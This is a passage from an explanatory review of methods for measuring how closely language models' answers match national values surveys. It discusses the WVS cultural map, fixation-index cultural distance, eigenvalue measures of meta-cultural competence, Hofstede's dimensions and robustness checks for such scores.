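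Two papers are more careful. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* uses the axes only as "high-level sociological anchors" and warns that treating national averages as the truth turns a partial view into the standard. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* states the theory openly in its introduction and gives evidence against its simplest version, which makes it hard to treat Sweden's position as every country's destination. The evidence includes the return to survival and traditional values in several Soviet successor states after their economies collapsed, a traditionalist reaction in some rich democracies, and Jackson and Medvedev's finding that countries' values have been moving apart.

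### Evidence of harm, and how to get it

There is good evidence that language models lean toward self-expression values, and some evidence that many people therefore don't get the replies they would prefer. There is much less evidence that alignment scores lead anyone to rank cultures. None of these studies tests how readers understand the scores, or whether developers treat some countries differently after seeing them. Tao and colleagues suggest that the models' leaning could make people who write with GPT express more trust or more support for gender equality than they intended, but they say the effect on real interactions needs further research. The model's answers would cause that harm even if the map didn't exist.

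An experiment could test for a ranking effect directly. Researchers would recruit people in several countries, including Jordan, Mexico, Japan and Sweden, and show each of them the same model's distances from the same twenty countries. They would randomly vary three things:

- **The layout:** the usual map, or the same map turned upside down and mirrored, so that Sweden is in the lower left.
- **The names of the axes:** the usual names, or plain descriptions of the questions.
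- **The list of distances:** sorted from nearest to farthest, or alphabetical.

A control group would see no map or distances. It is essential because many people already have opinions about which countries are advanced, and the experiment has to measure what the scores add. Afterwards, everyone would rate how advanced each country is, how reasonable its people's values are, and whether a large distance means that the model or the country should change. About 400 people per group would give the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups.

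The comparisons would separate the possible causes. If mirroring the map changed the ratings, the layout would be part of the problem. If only the sorted list changed them, researchers could fix the problem by presenting their results differently. If no version differed from the control group by more than a small margin, the objection would lose most of its practical importance, even though the arithmetic would still put the cultures in order.

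A second study should test what AI developers do, because that matters more than readers' opinions. In a realistic task, developers would receive a report on a model with equally large errors for Jordan and Sweden, and a fixed budget for correcting them. One group would see the names of the countries and of the map's axes. A second would see the same errors with the countries identified only by letters and the axes unnamed. If the first group spent much more on Sweden and the second divided the money evenly, the country names or axis names would be affecting their decisions. A third group, given the country names but not the axis names, would show whether the cause was the map or what developers already believed about the two countries.

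## Measures that do without the two axes

Researchers who distrust the two axes can compare models with people directly on the survey questions, which removes loadings and rotation from the calculation. But they still have to choose the questions, a way to compare the answers and often a reference country, and these choices can reintroduce a theory or a ranking of countries.

### Comparing answers one question at a time

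The most direct method compares, for each question, the share of people who gave each answer with the share of a model's replies that gave it. This preserves disagreements that an average hides. Suppose half a country rates abortion at 1 and the other half at 10. A model that answers 5 half the time and 6 the other half matches the country's average of 5.5, although nobody there shares its view. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* found that models' simulated answers vary less than people's, so averages could easily mislead in this way.

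Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, go part of the way toward comparing full distributions. They asked nine models from three families (OpenAI's turbo series, Google's Gemma and AI2's OLMo) to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and write down the replies. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese and named no country, since real users seldom mention theirs. GPT-4.1-mini then labelled each imagined reply as for, against or neither. The share in favour leaves out the "neither" replies, so seven for, one against and two neither would give 7/8, or 87.5 percent. The alignment score is the rank correlation across topics between these shares and those in the WVS and the European Values Study.

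The method therefore reduces each topic to one number and scores only the order of the topics. If 90, 70, 40 and 20 percent of a country favour four things, a model whose figures are 60, 55, 50 and 45 percent gets a perfect score. The method assumes that a language can represent a culture, but it has no theory of development and doesn't rank countries.

The main result is that better language skills do not reliably bring closer alignment. Alignment rose with skill in all four languages among the Gemma models, but among OpenAI's models it fell in English and Portuguese and showed no clear trend in the other two. The highest scores were around 0.7, while most pairs of countries in the study correlate at 0.7 to 0.95. The two kinds of correlation differ slightly, but even the best model was about as far from its target population as two rather dissimilar countries are from each other.

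Rystrøm and colleagues also tested whether the models matched American values better than local ones. All nine did in English and Portuguese, one did in Danish and none did in Dutch. They suggest that training data is more uniform in a language spoken mainly in one country. But an earlier version of the paper, which tested six models, found this bias in none of them in Portuguese and in five in Dutch. Adding the OLMo models can't explain the reversal, because the results also changed for the model families they had already tested. Between versions, they also changed the labelling model and revised how they selected and coded the questions. Conclusions from a measure without axes can evidently depend on scoring choices too.

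Separate results for each subject can reveal errors that cancel out in an overall average. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini in each country's survey languages whether various acts are justifiable. The model condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging more strongly than people do almost everywhere. On homosexuality, abortion and divorce (the items that compare best across cultures), as well as euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered near those of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (*WEIRD*) countries. The paper also describes the model as more restrictive on these subjects than people in other countries, which is hard to reconcile with that clustering and may be a sign error. In an average across all subjects, too much strictness about bribery could offset too much permissiveness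 about abortion, making the model seem well aligned with a country it misrepresents on both.

### Cultural distance from many questions

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, combine many questions into one distance without first finding axes. They borrow the *fixation index* from population genetics, treating each question like a place in the genome and each answer like a gene variant:

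$$F_{ST} = \frac{H_T - H_g}{H_T}$$

Here $H_g$ is the chance that two people from the same country give different answers, averaged over the two countries, and $H_T$ is the same chance for two people drawn from both countries pooled together. If 80 percent say yes in one country and 40 percent in the other, the chances within each country are 0.32 and 0.48, so $H_g$ is 0.40. In the pooled population 60 percent say yes, so $H_T$ is 0.48 and the index is (0.48 − 0.40)/0.48, or 0.17. The index is 0 when the shares are equal and 1 when everyone in one country says yes and everyone in the other says no. The cultural distance is the average of the index over all the questions.

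The data came from 170,247 people in 80 countries, surveyed between 2005 and 2014. Because people in some countries avoid the ends of answer scales, Muthukrishna and colleagues merged graded answers such as "very important" and "rather important". This removes some response bias, but also real differences in how strongly people feel.

The index is based on cultural evolution theory, which explains differences between groups by migration, selection and whom people learn from. The theory does not predict that societies will move toward Sweden. Someone who rejects the theory can still interpret the index, because it is the share of variation that lies between two countries.

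However, this measure of cultural distance treats each question separately. Two countries have a distance of zero if the same share of people gives each answer, even if trusting people are tolerant in one country and intolerant in the other. *Cultures as networks of cultural traits* (2020) measured how attitudes depend on one another in WVS data and found many countries that were close in their attitudes but far apart in these dependencies, and vice versa. A small cultural distance is therefore not evidence of measurement invariance.

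### Every origin makes its own list

Muthukrishna and colleagues publish each country's distance from the United States and from China. The table gives some of them.

| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Zambia | 0.083 | 0.162 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
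| Jordan | 0.195 | 0.193 |

Vietnam is near the bottom of the American list and at the top of the Chinese one. Neither list ranks countries by modernity, since Zambia is closer than Sweden to both the United States and China. Muthukrishna and colleagues stress that cultures don't lie on one line from WEIRD to non-WEIRD. Sweden and Colombia, for example, are about equally far from the United States and about equally far from China, but they are 0.261 apart, which is farther than any country in the data is from the United States.

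Still, a list sorted by distance from one country makes that country the standard, and the choice matters even between similar countries. Switching from the United States to Britain changes the distances more than discarding half the questions at random. Distances from the United States correlate at 0.83 with distances from Britain, but when the researchers recalculated the American distances with a random half of the questions, the results correlated at 0.95 with the originals.

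In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) used the American list to study OpenAI's GPT. They collected 1,000 answers from GPT to each question and kept 262 survey variables for 65 nations. For each nation, they correlated people's average answers with GPT's. The correlation tended to be lower for nations culturally farther from the United States (r = −0.70 across the 49 nations with both figures). In a separate cluster analysis, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay and farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

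The similarity followed development even more closely, correlating at 0.85 with both the UN's Human Development Index and the logarithm of GDP per person. With this few countries, the difference between 0.70 and 0.85 is only suggestive. But if GPT simply answered like an American, distance from the United States would probably be the better predictor. The order by wealth that the previous section derived on the map therefore also appears in a measure that uses neither axis. It must come largely from the model's answers or the survey's questions, so abandoning the map would not remove it.

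Atari and colleagues also ran a PCA on all the variables in the larger set of questions. GPT was near WEIRD countries on the first two components, but on the third and fourth it was an outlier compared with every human population. A two-dimensional map would not show this difference.

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compares models' and people's answers question by question. Separately, it explicitly ranks countries by a WEIRD score, the average of five indicators rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The similarity figures don't depend on this score, so a reader who rejects the ranking can still use them.

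### Which countries a model treats as alike

Comparing all pairs of countries avoids choosing one as the standard. When Vicario and colleagues did this, GPT-4o-mini made the world look more alike than it is. WEIRD countries were often closer to the rest of the world in its answers than in the surveys, while distances within each group rose slightly or stayed about the same.

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies cultural knowledge by comparing pairs of countries. The researchers asked eight models about 170 countries in nine domains, including food, religion, currency and house numbers. According to MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), they recorded the probability a model gave to every possible answer for each country, then calculated how similar these probabilities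 were for each pair of countries.

Two numbers summarize the resulting table of similarities. *Effective rank* estimates how many distinct patterns it contains, and the *spectral gap ratio* measures how far the countries share one dominant pattern. Both come from the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which give the strength of its independent patterns. In their simplest versions, with $p_i$ as each eigenvalue's share of the total,

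$$\text{effective rank} = e^{-\sum p_i \ln p_i} \qquad \text{gap ratio} = \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}{\lambda_1}$$

Here is what they give for four invented countries, where a similarity of 1 means identical answers:

| Pattern of similarity | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Gap ratio | Real domain like this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four identical | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | House numbers |
| Two identical pairs, nothing shared between them | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | Religion |
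| Nothing shared | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | Currency |
| Every pair has similarity 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.8 | Food |

To provide a human baseline, 80 people from 16 world regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. All eight models put food in the same category as currency, treating cuisines as entirely different from one another. The researchers think models learn national dishes as stereotyped labels. Larger models did not reliably do better, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model outperformed the 70-billion-parameter one.

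The researchers also tested whether the measure has practical value. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025), a position paper, had argued that AI systems need both facts about particular cultures and skills for dealing with unfamiliar ones. In 1,200 simulated conversations about recipes, the Llama models, which had done well on the structural measure, asked better questions and gave more suitable recipes. Human volunteers broadly agreed with the automated judge's ranking, though they found the recipes repetitive.

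This method puts no country first, but its two numbers don't show which countries are alike. If a model paired Sweden with Jordan and Norway with Egypt, the eigenvalues would be the same as if it had paired Sweden with Norway and Jordan with Egypt. The human ranking wouldn't reveal this mistake either, because it covers only how much countries differ. The domains also test knowledge, so a model could answer correctly about every country's food and religion and still give Finnish answers when asked about its own values.

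The underlying theory, Cultural Consensus Theory, comes from anthropology and infers shared beliefs from patterns of agreement. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies it to domains of the WVS, which brings it closer to values. There, larger models generally showed stronger consensus across groups of several countries, which is an improvement only where the countries do agree.

### Hofstede's and Schwartz's dimensions

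Another option is to use different axes. Hofstede's original four dimensions, which include individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power), came from surveys of IBM staff between 1967 and 1973. Schwartz's dimensions, such as hierarchy versus egalitarianism, came from a theory of the values that regulate life in a society. Neither framework is about stages of economic development.

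Both still rely on comparing averages across countries, so they have the same problem with translation and response habits. Averages also hide variation within countries. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on Hofstede's individualism, though beliefs vary much more among Brazilians than among Turks. Rystrøm and colleagues note that scoring models with Hofstede's formulas, like using the map's loadings, assumes that dimensions found in humans also apply to models.

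Hofstede's dimensions may also have an unstated reference point. A country's individualism correlates at −0.51 with its cultural distance from the United States and at −0.02 with its distance from China. For long-term orientation, which Hofstede added later, the correlations are −0.23 and −0.55. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that Western researchers may have studied mainly what looked unusual from the West. They also suggest that Western countries may really be unusual, and consider the two explanations compatible.

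### Cheap improvements for users of the map

Researchers who keep the two axes can fix several of these problems with data they already have. They can print the ten answers beside the coordinates, so that readers can see whether a model near Sweden agrees with Swedes about both trust and homosexuality. They can also report the typical gap across the ten standardized answers:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}(z_{mk} - z_{ck})^2}$$

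where $z_{mk}$ is the model's answer to question $k$ and $z_{ck}$ is the country's average. If a model is right on top of Sweden on the map but $D$ is 1, its answers typically differ from the Swedish average by a full standard deviation.

Reporting uncertainty is nearly as easy if the researchers used several prompts. They can resample the survey respondents and the prompts many times, recalculating every distance each time. For a claim that a model is closer to Finland than to the Netherlands, the useful interval is for the *difference* between the two distances, because an error in the model's position affects both.

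One sentence is enough to say that the axes come from modernization theory and that researchers dispute both the theory and the comparability of the scores.

Finally, researchers can check whether a conclusion depends on one question. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) recalculated the similarity between models and Chinese and American participants after removing each WVS question in turn. Only removing the question about homosexuality significantly changed the relationship between a model's origin and its closeness to each nationality. The same check on the map means running the component analysis ten times, leaving out a different one of the ten questions each time, and calculating each result with and without the usual stretching of the axes. If Finland is the nearest country in all twenty versions, the paper can report that, but if the nearest country varies among Finland, Andorra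 and the Netherlands, it should name all three.
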